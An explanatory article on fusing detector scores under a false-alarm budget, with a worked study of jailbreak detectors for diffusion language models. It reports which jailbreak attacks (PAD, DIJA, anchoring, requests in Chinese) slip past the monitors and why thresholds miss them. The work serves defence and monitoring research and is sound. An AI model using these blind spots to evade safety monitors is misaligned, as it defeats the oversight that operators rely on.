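# Shared thresholds on fused detector scores and separate false-alarm budgets

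## Scores, thresholds and the false-alarm budget

A monitoring system checks a stream of cases, such as prompts to a language model, sensor readings from a chemical plant or patients on a hospital ward, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Such systems often contain several detectors, because different kinds of problems leave different traces. They also have a limit on false alarms, because a person, or a slower system that costs more to run, has to investigate every alarm. To keep several detectors within one limit, designers can merge the detectors' outputs into a single number and put one threshold on it, or they can let each detector raise alarms separately within its own share of the limit.

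A shared threshold on fused scores and separate thresholds for each detector give the same result in most cases. They disagree when one detector gives a strong reading and the rest give nothing, which a shared threshold tends to miss, and when every detector gives a middling reading, which separate thresholds tend to miss. How much each design misses can be calculated with fairly simple probability once a few terms are defined.

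### From a score to an alarm

A detector gives each case a *score*, a number that is higher when the case looks more suspicious. The operator chooses a *threshold*, and the system raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. Any alarm on a *benign case*, one in which nothing is wrong, is false. The *false-alarm rate* (often FPR in papers) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, and the *detection rate* (TPR, or recall) is the share of harmful or faulty cases that raise one. The *false-alarm budget* is the highest false-alarm rate, or the most false alarms per day, that the operator accepts.

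The budget comes first and the threshold follows from it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set out the usual recipe for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a language model past its safety training. Take a set C of benign prompts, score them all, and pick a budget α. The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of those scores:

τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

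The system then raises an alarm for a new prompt x if s(x) > τ. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 benign prompts, about ten score above the threshold. The prompts in C are *validation data*, cases that the operator sets aside to choose a threshold before testing or deploying the detector.

This calculation uses no attack data, which is convenient because operators usually have plenty of ordinary traffic and few examples of the attacks they fear. But the threshold depends on the few highest benign scores, so it can shift a lot when benign scores are heavy-tailed or the validation set is small. The budget also holds only for traffic that resembles the validation data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a nominal 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then measured the actual rate on benign prompts from real chatbot users. These users wrote differently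 from the curators, so MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations in the model with stored benign and malicious examples, had a false-alarm rate between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model.

Many papers summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. AUROC measures ranking and involves no threshold. It averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates that no operator would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors with a high AUROC that caught only a small fraction of the attacks in some families at their actual threshold.

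### From a rate to a day's work

Whether 1% is a small false-alarm rate depends on how often the detector decides. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested eleven detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real liquid-sodium test loop, with one reading every 30 seconds. A detector that decides on every reading makes 2,880 decisions a day, which means about 3 false alarms a day at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and about 29 at 1%. Blakely reported results mainly at 0.1% and left each site to decide what its control room will tolerate.

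The *alarm unit* is whatever one alarm counts against: a call, a request, an episode or a day. Readers can infer little about workload from a rate without a unit. One of Blakely's detectors, a neural network that reads a sliding window of data, produces about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each reading. It makes about 144 decisions a day, so with a false-alarm budget of 0.1% it raises a false alarm roughly once a week, while the reading-by-reading detector raises three a day under the same budget. The detection rate in that study is also a share of readings. A detector that flags a tenth of the readings during an hour-long disturbance has a detection rate of 10%, even though it has flagged the disturbance a dozen times.

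The alarm unit matters just as much for monitors that score a language model's answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose such a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of benign tokens and each answer has 500 tokens. If these false alarms were independent, about 39% of benign answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) would raise at least one. *TERM* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, uses the whole sequence as the alarm unit. It takes the highest score in each benign sequence and chooses the threshold on those maxima, so that at most 5% of benign training sequences set off an alert.

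An operator can also start with a tolerable workload and calculate the threshold from it. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) does this for a network-security system with 2,492 detectors, two for each internal address. The detectors had no common scale and kept updating themselves, so nobody could tune them by hand. The researchers used each detector's own probability model of normal traffic to convert its scores into *tail p-values*. A score's tail p-value is the share of benign cases that score at least as high. If the model is right, a benign event has a tail p-value of β or less with probability at most β. Alerting on those values then produces at most βN alerts in expectation from N events, so an operator who can handle M alerts sets β = M/N.

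On a synthetic data set the system produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes, about 4,650 a minute. For a limit of one alert a minute, the formula gives a threshold of β = 0.000215, which produced 0.64 alerts a minute. The customary thresholds of 0.003 and 0.02 produced about 14 and 50 alerts a minute. Lowering the threshold from 0.003 to 0.000215 also reduced the share of attack events that raised an alert from 7.6% to 0.4%.

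The guarantee depends on how accurately the detector models normal behaviour. In a second test, on real traffic from an office network, Bridges and colleagues examined a detector that modelled normal traffic as a Gaussian distribution. A cut-off of 0.01 should have produced two alerts in 200 events but produced more than 60, because the real distribution had much thicker tails. An operator who sees such an excess can tell that the model is wrong, but only after the false-alarm budget has been used up. Counting actual benign cases avoids this mistake, provided there are enough of them.

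Some false-alarm budgets can also be out of reach because a detector produces too few distinct scores. One of Blakely's detectors produced about 11 distinct scores across some 11,500 benign readings. That leaves hardly any choice of threshold near a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and Blakely dropped the detector from the comparisons at fixed budgets.

### Ways to combine detectors

A *fused score* is one number that combines several detectors' scores. The simplest is their sum, and another is their maximum. A fitted combination weights the scores, and a statistical model such as logistic regression learns the weights from labelled benign and harmful cases.

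Adding scores or taking their maximum makes sense only if the scores share a scale. *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (2018) describes two ground-penetrating-radar detectors whose scores can differ by orders of magnitude, so that one dominates a weighted average. Suppose two independent detectors have normally distributed benign scores, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, and their sum has a false-alarm budget of 1%. An attack that raises the narrower detector's score by three of its own standard deviations then has only a 2% chance of detection. The usual remedies are to convert each score to a z-score, by subtracting its benign mean and dividing by its benign standard deviation, or to a tail p-value.

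Alternatively, each detector can keep its own threshold and its own share of the budget, and its alarms then form an *alarm stream*. Under the *any-alarm rule* (OR), the system alarms if at least one detector crosses its threshold; under the *all-alarm rule* (AND), it alarms only if every detector does. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), a study of sepsis in newborns, points out that both are special cases of a rule that requires k alarms out of n. That study used a weighted vote, in which more reliable detectors count for more. All these rules combine yes-or-no decisions, so they treat a detector's score the same whether it is far above the threshold or just past it.

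If the detectors are independent on benign cases, the false-alarm rate of the all-alarm rule is the product of their rates. *False Alarm Rate based Statistical Detection Limit for Astronomical Photon Detectors* (2024) uses this for M identical detectors, whose joint rate is the single rate raised to the power M. Two detectors can then each false-alarm on 10% of benign cases and together meet a 1% budget. Without independence, the 1% rate is not guaranteed. If the same unusual benign cases set off both detectors, the joint rate can be as high as 10%.

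The any-alarm rule has a much more robust guarantee. By the *union bound*, its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the detectors' rates, however they depend on each other. This holds because a benign case that sets off two detectors adds to both of their rates but causes only one system alarm. An operator with a budget α and k detectors can therefore give each detector α/k and be sure of staying within α. Statisticians call this equal split the Bonferroni correction. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to give each of three jailbreak signals a third of the budget.

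The bound can leave part of the budget unused. *Joint calibration* recovers that part by setting the thresholds from the detectors' combined behaviour on benign data. The amount recovered depends on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap. Suppose two detectors each false-alarm on 0.5% of benign cases. If they never do so on the same case, the total is exactly 1%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.995², or 0.9975%. If they always alarm together, it is 0.5%, and half the budget is unused. For independent detectors, the number of detectors matters little, since splitting 1% equally among thousands of them still gives a total above 0.995%. Joint calibration is therefore worthwhile only when the detectors tend to false-alarm on the same benign cases.

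### Two detectors and a 1% budget

Let A and B be two detectors whose scores on benign cases are independent and standard normal. The false-alarm budget is 1%.

On benign cases, the sum of the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of a standard normal distribution begins at 2.33, so the alarm threshold for the sum is 2.33 × 1.41 = 3.29. With separate alarms, each detector has a false-alarm budget of 0.5% and raises an alarm above 2.58.

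Take a case with the reading (2.8, 0). The fused system doesn't raise an alarm because the sum, 2.8, is well below 3.29. The separate system does, because detector A's score is above 2.58. With the reading (1.9, 1.9), only the fused system raises an alarm, since the sum is 3.8 but both scores are well below 2.58. In the first reading, B's score of 0 is its average for benign cases, so it isn't evidence that the case is benign. Including B in the sum adds noise, which raises the threshold to 3.29 from the 2.33 that A would have by itself.

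How often such readings occur depends on the attack. Suppose an attack raises A's mean by 3 and doesn't change B's. The sum then has mean 3 and exceeds 3.29 in 42% of attacks, while separate alarms catch 67%. An operator who knew in advance that only A would move could give A the whole budget and catch 75%, which is 8 percentage points more than separate alarms and 33 more than the sum. Suppose instead that the attack raises both means by 1.5. The sum still has mean 3 and catches 42%. Each detector exceeds 2.58 in only 14% of attacks, and at least one does in 26%, so separate alarms catch 26%.

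| Rule, with a 1% false-alarm rate | Alarm condition | Attack raises A by 3 | Attack raises both by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A + B above 3.29 | 42% | 42% |
| Separate alarms | A or B above 2.58 | 67% | 26% |
| All-alarm rule | A and B both above 1.28 | 10% | 34% |
| A alone | A above 2.33 | 75% | 20% |
| Fisher's method | product of tail p-values below 0.0013 | 62% | 39% |

The last row shows that a fused score need not behave like a sum of raw scores. Ronald Fisher's method multiplies the tail p-values, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. It catches both of the readings above, though it barely catches (2.8, 0). It scores 5 points below separate alarms on the one-sided attack and 3 points below the sum on the two-sided one. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) observe in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* that Fisher's method is especially sensitive to the smallest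 p-value. This explains why it does well here, since the logarithm of a very small p-value is so large in magnitude that an unremarkable reading elsewhere cannot offset it.

The difference between summing scores and using separate alarms grows with more detectors. Suppose ten independent detectors have a total false-alarm budget of 1%. If an attack raises one detector's score by 3, a threshold on the sum catches it 8% of the time, because the other nine detectors add only noise. Separate alarms, at 0.1% each, catch it 47% of the time. If the attack instead raises all ten scores by 1, the sum catches it 80% of the time and separate alarms 17%. Fisher's method has a similar weakness. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) notes that its power can be poor when only some of the p-values carry a signal, even though it is optimal in a certain large-sample sense.

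Separate alarms perform as well as they do partly because normal distributions have thin tails. Going from one detector to ten cuts each detector's budget tenfold but raises its threshold only from 2.33 to 3.09. The operator can also split the budget unequally. If A gets 0.9% and B gets 0.1% in the two-detector system, an attack that raises A by 3 has a 74% chance of detection, almost as high as with A alone, and one that raises B by 3 has a 47% chance.

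If A and B are positively correlated on benign cases, their sum varies more, so it needs a higher threshold and catches fewer attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to 4.03, and the sum catches 28% of the attacks that raise A by 3. Separate alarms can keep their thresholds at 2.58 and still catch at least 66% of these attacks.

This would have been hard to predict from the AUROC. With independent detectors, the sum has an AUROC of 0.93 for the attack on A, and A alone has 0.98. Both look like good detectors, but at the 1% false-alarm budget the sum catches 42% of attacks and A alone catches 75%.

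### The best rule depends on the attack

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, published by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in 1933, identifies the rule with the highest detection rate among all rules with a false-alarm rate of at most α. This rule uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a reading under attack divided by its probability on benign cases. It alarms when the ratio exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals α. The rule is optimal because it selects the readings that bring the most detections per false alarm until the false-alarm budget is used up.

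The likelihood ratio is a single fused score with a single threshold, and no arrangement of separate alarms can beat the right fused score. But the ratio's numerator depends on the attack, so the right score does too. For the attack that raises A by 3, the likelihood ratio of a reading (a, b) is exp(3a − 4.5). This ignores b, so the best rule uses A alone and detects 75% of attacks. For the attack that raises both scores by 1.5, the ratio is exp(1.5(a + b) − 2.25), which grows with the sum, so the best rule uses the sum and detects 42%. No single rule achieves both rates. In statistical terms, there is no "uniformly most powerful" test, and *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) remarks that such a test seldom exists when a hypothesis covers a range of possibilities.

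Monitors usually don't know the attack distribution either. *Combine and Conquer* (2024), which merges detectors of unfamiliar inputs to machine-learning models, abandons the optimal test because one of the two distributions is unknown and the other is hard to estimate. It instead uses general-purpose methods of combining p-values, including Fisher's.

A fitted combination estimates the ratio from the attacks in its training set, and it can be badly wrong for other attacks. For the detectors with a benign correlation of 0.5, the best combination fitted to attacks that raise A by 3 is A minus half of B. Subtracting half of B cancels the part of A's benign noise that B predicts. This combination catches 87% of those attacks, more than any rule in the table. But it catches only 7% of attacks that raise both detectors by 1.5, and almost none that raise B by 3, because a higher B score now lowers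 the combined score.

What if the operator expects that an attack will move one detector but cannot say which? Suppose half of the attacks raise A by 3 and the other half raise B by 3. The likelihood ratio is then the average of the two ratios:

½ exp(3a − 4.5) + ½ exp(3b − 4.5)

Exponentials grow so fast that the larger reading almost always decides whether the optimal likelihood-ratio rule alarms. At (2.8, 0) the two terms are 24.7 and 0.006. At (1.9, 1.9) they are 1.7 each. A 1% false-alarm budget puts the threshold at about 13, so the rule alarms on the first reading and not the second, as separate alarms do. The two rules differ only in a small region where both readings are high and nearly equal, such as (2.4, 2.4), where only the likelihood-ratio rule alarms. To the nearest percentage point, both rules detect 67% of these attacks.

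The lemma therefore leaves the choice between the designs open. The choice depends on how one expects attacks to affect the scores, which benign validation data cannot show. Someone who expects an attack to raise every detector's score a little should add the scores. If they instead expect it to raise one detector's score a lot, without knowing which, the resulting fused score is effectively the same as separate alarms.

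Heard and Rubin-Delanchy generalize this point. They start from Allan Birnbaum's 1954 result that any combination that is monotonic in the individual p-values is optimal against some alternative, and they identify that alternative for each of the standard methods. Stouffer's method, which adds scores on a normal scale, is most powerful when all the means shift by the same amount, as in the two-sided attack above. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) quotes Birnbaum's conclusion that choosing a method requires considering the particular kinds of tests at hand.

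### The maximum as separate alarms

Taking the maximum of two detectors' scores is equivalent to taking the minimum of their p-values, once both scores are converted to tail p-values so that the highest score has the smallest p-value. Alarming when the smaller p-value is at most 0.5% is the same as alarming when at least one detector is in its own top 0.5%, which is the any-alarm rule with an equal split. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) accordingly treats Bonferroni's correction as a way of combining p-values by taking the minimum and multiplying it by the number of tests.

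Only the calibration can differ. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) gives the exact combined value under Leonard Tippett's method for two independent p-values as 1 − (1 − min)², where min is the smaller of the two. Setting this to 1% gives each detector a budget of 0.5013%, compared with 0.5% under the equal split. On the normal scale, the threshold drops from 2.576 to 2.575. The gain is larger when the detectors are correlated, as with any joint calibration. Bach and colleagues describe their any-alarm rule as already a maximum over the separate thresholds, and their maximum of z-scores as the same rule with joint calibration. The equivalence is looser for z-scores than for tail p-values, because two detectors can reach three standard deviations at quite different rates on benign data, and the one with heavier tails then uses up most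 of the shared budget.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy judge the minimum p-value, Tippett's method, "very difficult to justify in practice". They find it exactly optimal for an odd alternative, in which one test has a surprisingly small p-value and all the others behave as benign except that they can never be more extreme than it. In one of their simulations, where every test carried a signal as unusually small measurements, it was practically useless. Their warning is fair for pooling studies that all measure the same effect, but it applies less to monitoring, where an attack may well affect one detector and leave the rest alone. The optimal score for that situation is the average of exponentials above, and its logarithm, put on the detectors' scale, is always within 0.23 of a standard deviation of the maximum.

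## Jailbreak detection with three signals and four ways to combine them

The example with detectors A and B assumed normally distributed scores and attacks of a known size. Real scores can have tails that don't fit a normal distribution, and an attack can even lower a detector's score. Bach and colleagues combined the same three jailbreak signals in four ways and compared the results at a fixed false-alarm budget, so their study is a good test of how well the theory applies to real scores.

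The three signals come from diffusion language models. Most language models write an answer one token at a time, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step it predicts all the remaining blanks again, so a monitor can follow how the predictions for the same blank change. The signals use predictions that the model makes anyway, and they need no training.

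### What the signals measure

The *starting ratio* (the paper's "step-0 ratio") is measured before the model fills in its first blank. It is the probability of 36 refusal tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", divided by the probability of 32 compliance tokens, such as "sure" and "here". A model with safety training already tends to favour refusal tokens when a request is harmful, so a high ratio is suspicious.

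*Overall drift* ("SED slope") is how fast the predictions across the whole vocabulary move away from the initial ones during the first half of the process. *Refusal drift* ("ΔE slope") is how fast the balance between refusal and compliance tokens moves towards compliance during the first quarter. An attack that hides its intent at the start still has to steer the model away from a refusal later, and Bach and colleagues expect this to speed up at least one kind of drift.

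The attacks were direct harmful requests, two template attacks called PAD and DIJA, and an attack called anchoring, in an early and a late version. Each attack condition had 920 prompts. The 450 benign prompts were 200 ordinary instructions from a collection called AlpacaEval and 250 from XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. The main models were LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Each signal had these AUROCs:

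| Model | Attack | Starting ratio | Overall drift | Refusal drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Direct request | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| LLaDA-8B | PAD | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| LLaDA-8B | DIJA | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| LLaDA-8B | Late anchoring | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Dream-7B | Direct request | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Dream-7B | PAD | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Dream-7B | DIJA | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
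| Dream-7B | Late anchoring | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Apart from late anchoring, most attacks have one signal that ranks them well, but which signal that is depends on the attack and the model. For example, overall drift ranks PAD well on LLaDA-8B, while refusal drift does on Dream-7B. This is close to the case where an attack moves one detector and the operator doesn't know which one.

Several AUROCs are far below 0.5. On LLaDA-8B, a random DIJA prompt has a higher starting ratio than a random benign prompt only 17% of the time. A detector that alarms on high ratios therefore does worse than chance against DIJA, but one that alarms on low ratios would work fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

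### Separate alarms with a third of the budget each

Under the any-alarm rule with a total budget of 10%, each signal may flag 15 of the 450 benign prompts.

| Model | Attack | Detected with a 5% budget | Detected with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Direct request | 75% | 78% |
| LLaDA-8B | PAD | 14% | 26% |
| LLaDA-8B | DIJA | 8% | 20% |
| LLaDA-8B | Late anchoring | 84% | 89% |
| Dream-7B | Direct request | 78% | 82% |
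| Dream-7B | PAD | 85% | 91% |
| Dream-7B | DIJA | 56% | 70% |
| Dream-7B | Late anchoring | 94% | 96% |

Both template attacks on LLaDA-8B mostly go undetected, even though overall drift has an AUROC of about 0.9 for each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, overall drift alone detects only 24% of PAD prompts on that model, whereas an AUROC of 0.90 would imply 57% if the scores were normal with equal spread. PAD prompts drift faster than benign ones on average, but the fastest-drifting benign prompts set the threshold, and they drift as fast as many of the attacks.

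Bach and colleagues describe the 5% limit as guaranteed, yet the measured false-alarm rate was 5.1% on both models. Rounding probably explains the excess. Each signal's share of the limit is a third of 5%, or 7.5 of the 450 prompts. If each signal flags 8 instead, the three can flag up to 24 prompts, or 5.3%. A rate of 5.1% corresponds to 23 prompts, which would mean one prompt set off two signals.

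The choice of benign prompts matters more than the rounding. Bach and colleagues set the thresholds on all 450 prompts together and name no separate benign test set for this measurement, so the 5.1% describes the same prompts that produced the thresholds. Each threshold depends on the eight highest benign scores, so the total rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower on new prompts of the same kind. When the researchers varied the answer length and the way the model fills in answers, recalibrating each time, the rate ranged from 9% to 12% against a target of 10%.

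Pooling two kinds of benign prompt also hides a difference between them. In another check, Bach and colleagues set thresholds on the AlpacaEval prompts alone, with a 5% false-alarm rate per signal. On LLaDA-8B, ten of the 200 AlpacaEval prompts exceeded the threshold for overall drift, and none of the 250 XSTest prompts did. This is reassuring for users who ask sensitive-sounding questions, but it also means that at least ten of the 15 pooled prompts allowed to exceed the threshold are ordinary instructions. If an operator's users send only ordinary instructions, overall drift would have a false-alarm rate of at least 5%, above its 3.3% share of the budget.

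Researchers compiled both collections to test models, so neither is a sample of a chatbot's traffic. The mismatch that Tehabsim and colleagues found for MTK was general. On WildChat, a set of real conversations, the false-alarm rate exceeded its 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

### Four rules at the same budget

For the main comparison, Bach and colleagues kept the three signals and a 10% false-alarm budget and changed only the rule for combining the signals. The maximum and the sum use z-scores, with one threshold set on the combined benign scores. The researchers tested the logistic combination by five-fold cross-validation, so it never scored a prompt used to fit it.

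| Model and attack | Any-alarm | Maximum of z-scores | Sum of z-scores | Logistic combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.7% to 9.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The any-alarm figures for LLaDA-8B are slightly higher in this table than in the paper's earlier one, which has 26% for PAD and 20% for DIJA at the same nominal budget. The comparisons between rules below use this table because all four of its columns come from one analysis.

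Three of the four rows are settings where the any-alarm rule does worst, and the table omits direct requests and anchoring, where separate alarms already catch most attacks. The table therefore shows more clearly what the other rules can gain than what they can lose.

### What joint calibration recovers

The maximum never does worse than separate alarms, but its gains are small. Out of 920 attack prompts, it catches about 7 more in the first row, 9 more in the second, 23 more in the third and none in the last. Since the maximum is nearly the same rule as separate alarms, most of the difference should come from calibration. Separate alarms with equal shares used between 8.7 and 9.3 points of a 10-point budget, while the maximum used all 10.

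The statistical basis for this comes from the testing of many hypotheses at once. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, explain that many strongly dependent tests carry only as much information as a smaller number of "effective" tests, so a correction for the full number is too strict. The Westfall-Young method instead finds out how the smallest p-value behaves when nothing is going on. It does this by shuffling the data, and a monitoring system can use benign cases for the same purpose:

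1. For each benign case, convert every detector's score to a tail p-value and keep the smallest.
2. Find the value that 10% of these smallest p-values fall at or below.
3. Let each detector alarm whenever its own tail p-value is at or below that value.

For three independent detectors, this raises each share only from 3.33% to 3.45%. If they always alarm together, each can have the whole 10%. Meinshausen and colleagues prove that no common threshold can do much better than the Westfall-Young one when there are very many tests, the dependence stays within fairly small groups, and few tests carry a real signal. That theorem doesn't apply to three detectors, but the calculation works the same way.

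The three jailbreak signals are close to independent on benign prompts. In the earlier any-alarm table, the measured false-alarm rate with a 10% budget was 9.3% on LLaDA-8B and 9.1% on Dream-7B, or 42 and 41 of the 450 prompts. The thresholds allowed 45 alarms, so only three or four fell on a prompt that another signal had already flagged. Fully independent signals would have flagged 43 or 44 prompts.

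The gap between high AUROCs and low detection rates comes more from overlap between benign prompts and attacks at the high end of the scores than from the union bound, which Bach and colleagues hold largely responsible. Joint calibration can't change that overlap. The union bound wasted about one point of a 10-point budget, and recovering that point raised detection by at most 2.5 points. Overall drift misses three quarters of PAD prompts on LLaDA-8B even when it has a 5% budget to itself, with no union bound involved.

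### Why the sum loses and fitting helps

On Dream-7B, refusal drift has an AUROC of 0.98 for PAD, while overall drift has 0.52 and the starting ratio has 0.39. Adding the three z-scores combines an excellent signal with one that is close to chance and one that tends to be lower for attacks than for harmless prompts, so detection falls from 91.2% to 84.1%. The loss is smaller than in the example with A and B because PAD changes refusal drift so much that noise from the other signals often doesn't hide it. On LLaDA-8B, where the best signal for DIJA is weaker, the sum catches 17.7% of attacks and the maximum catches 22.4%.

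Statisticians have also combined the two rules. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) proposes a test that uses both the sum and the maximum. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) does the same to detect changes in high-dimensional data, converting the two tests' p-values to a scale that gives very small ones heavy weight. An operator could use such a combination to hedge between broad and narrow attacks. It would add almost nothing on the measured jailbreak settings, because the sum beats the maximum only once, by half a percentage point.

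The logistic combination changes the results much more. On LLaDA-8B, it roughly doubles detection of PAD and somewhat more than doubles detection of DIJA. On LLaDA-1.5, it triples detection of DIJA. This is probably because it can give a signal a negative weight. A fitted rule can learn that an unusually low starting ratio is a sign of DIJA, whereas the any-alarm rule and the maximum ignore it and the sum counts it as evidence that the prompt is benign. For PAD on LLaDA-8B, the gain may come from putting most of the weight on overall drift and using the other two signals, which rank only slightly worse than chance, to cancel some of its benign variation.

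On Dream-7B the same method lowers detection of PAD from 91.2% to 78.0%, even though refusal drift alone catches 94% of those prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. A weighted sum can copy any single detector by giving the others zero weight, so much better weights were available. But logistic regression finds the weights that best fit all of its training cases, and these aren't necessarily the ones that catch the most attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. Fitting also lowers detection of direct requests on LLaDA-8B at a 5% budget, from 75.3% to 69.0%.

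Bach and colleagues conclude that fitting helps where no signal dominates and hurts where one does. That is right if "dominates" refers to detection at the threshold. But by AUROC, overall drift also dominates for PAD on LLaDA-8B, where fitting helps a great deal.

### The cost of an uninformative detector

Bach and colleagues also tested LLaDA-MoE-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. With a 10% false-alarm budget, the any-alarm rule caught 72% of direct requests and 85% of late anchoring attacks, but only 9% of PAD prompts and 10% of DIJA prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 8%, so it flagged DIJA prompts barely more often than benign ones. The low PAD rate is less worrying because the model refuses 83% of those prompts, which leaves little to detect.

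Overall drift separates DIJA prompts from benign ones well, with an AUROC of 0.85, but it gets only a third of the false-alarm budget. The other two thirds go to the starting ratio and refusal drift, which both tend to be lower for DIJA prompts than for benign ones, so their thresholds produce false alarms and detect hardly any DIJA prompts.

If scores were normally distributed, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch 57% of attacks using the whole 10% false-alarm budget. Sharing the budget equally with one uninformative detector would reduce this to 43%, and sharing it with two would reduce it to 36%. The measured detection rate was much lower, at 10%. The equal split therefore explains part of the failure, and the overlap between high benign scores and attack scores must explain much of the rest.

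If each additional slice of budget brings no more detections than the one before, tripling a detector's share can at most triple its detections, so overall drift could have caught at most 30% with the whole budget. Real scores don't always behave this way. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, for the attack family SAA on the model Llama-2, raising MTK's false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised its detection rate from 11% to 100%, because the attack scores sat in a narrow band just below the threshold. When scores cluster like that, a small cut in a detector's share can make it miss an entire family of attacks.

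One remedy is to remove weak detectors. *Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection* (2016) drops those that perform worse than chance before averaging the rest. This makes sense when all the detectors are meant to detect the same outliers, but in jailbreak detection it could easily remove a useful one. The starting ratio, for example, is far worse than chance for DIJA but is the best signal for direct requests. The risk is even clearer in Tehabsim and colleagues' results on Llama-2. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, had an average AUROC of only 0.57 across twelve attack families. Yet with a 1% false-alarm budget it caught every SAA prompt, while the four detectors that examine the model's internal state caught none.

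Unequal shares are a milder remedy. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, study a rule that multiplies each test's share by a weight. The weights average one, so the total budget stays the same. The best weight for a test with no signal is zero. They also find that good weights help a lot while bad ones usually do little harm, which suggests that even guessed weights may be worth trying.

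Part of that reassurance depends on having very many tests, as in genetics, where favouring a few barely reduces the shares of the rest. With three detectors, favouring one takes much more from the others. Suppose the scores are normal, the total false-alarm budget is 10%, and an attack raises one detector's score by two standard deviations. With an equal share of the budget, that detector catches 57% of attacks. It catches 72% if the operator gave it 80% of the budget, but 37% if the operator favoured another detector and left it a tenth. For unequal weights to beat an equal split, the operator would have to favour the right detector more than half the time.

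A detector can also become uninformative after deployment. When Bach and colleagues gave LLaDA-8B direct harmful requests in Chinese, they recalibrated the thresholds on Chinese benign prompts but kept the English token lists. The any-alarm rule's detection rate was 6%, compared with 78% in English. The model still refused 73% of the requests, but in Chinese, and the starting ratio counted only English words. Neither kind of drift compensated for this failure, because a direct request doesn't disturb the predictions the way a template does. Monitoring the false-alarm rate would not have revealed the failure, since recalibration keeps that rate near its target whether or not the detector works. Token lists derived from Chinese prompts raised the starting ratio's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.96.

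### Choosing between the maximum and a fitted rule

Bach and colleagues recommend the maximum of z-scores as the default and the logistic combination where labelled attacks are available. The maximum beat the sum in three of the four settings and needed no attack data, which is a better argument for it than the theoretical one they also give. They prove that an attack must change the model's predictions by at least a certain amount to push it from refusal to compliance, and they argue that the excess must therefore show up in at least one part of the vocabulary. But the theorem sets a minimum for the total change. With two parts, at least one must supply half of that minimum or more, and this is as good a reason for adding the parts as for taking the larger.

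The maximum of z-scores splits false alarms evenly only if the signals have similar tails. Suppose two signals have normal benign scores and a third has the same standard deviation but follows a double-exponential distribution, which produces extreme values more often. The third signal then causes about 36% of the false alarms with a 10% budget, close to an equal share, but about 73% with a 1% budget. Outliers in the benign data can distort z-scores further. The four-rule comparison used a 10% budget, where unequal tails skew the shares less than they would at 1%. For a tighter budget, joint calibration on tail p-values keeps the shares equal, but it takes more benign data than this study had, since each signal's third of a 1% budget would be only 1.5 of the 450 prompts.

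The logistic combination needs labelled attacks that resemble future ones. Cross-validation tests it on new prompts but not on new kinds of attack, so its gains on PAD and DIJA are weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack that nobody has labelled yet. Tehabsim and colleagues' results suggest how much a fitted detector's performance can vary across attacks it wasn't trained on. They trained a linear probe, a logistic regression on the model's internal state, without using the twelve attack families in their test. With a 5% budget on Llama-2, it caught an average of 70% of prompts per family, but only 0.2% of SAA prompts.

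Adding examples of the missing attack doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference examples with examples resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other families from 47% to under 10%.

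## Outliers in the reference scores of biometric matching and inference checks

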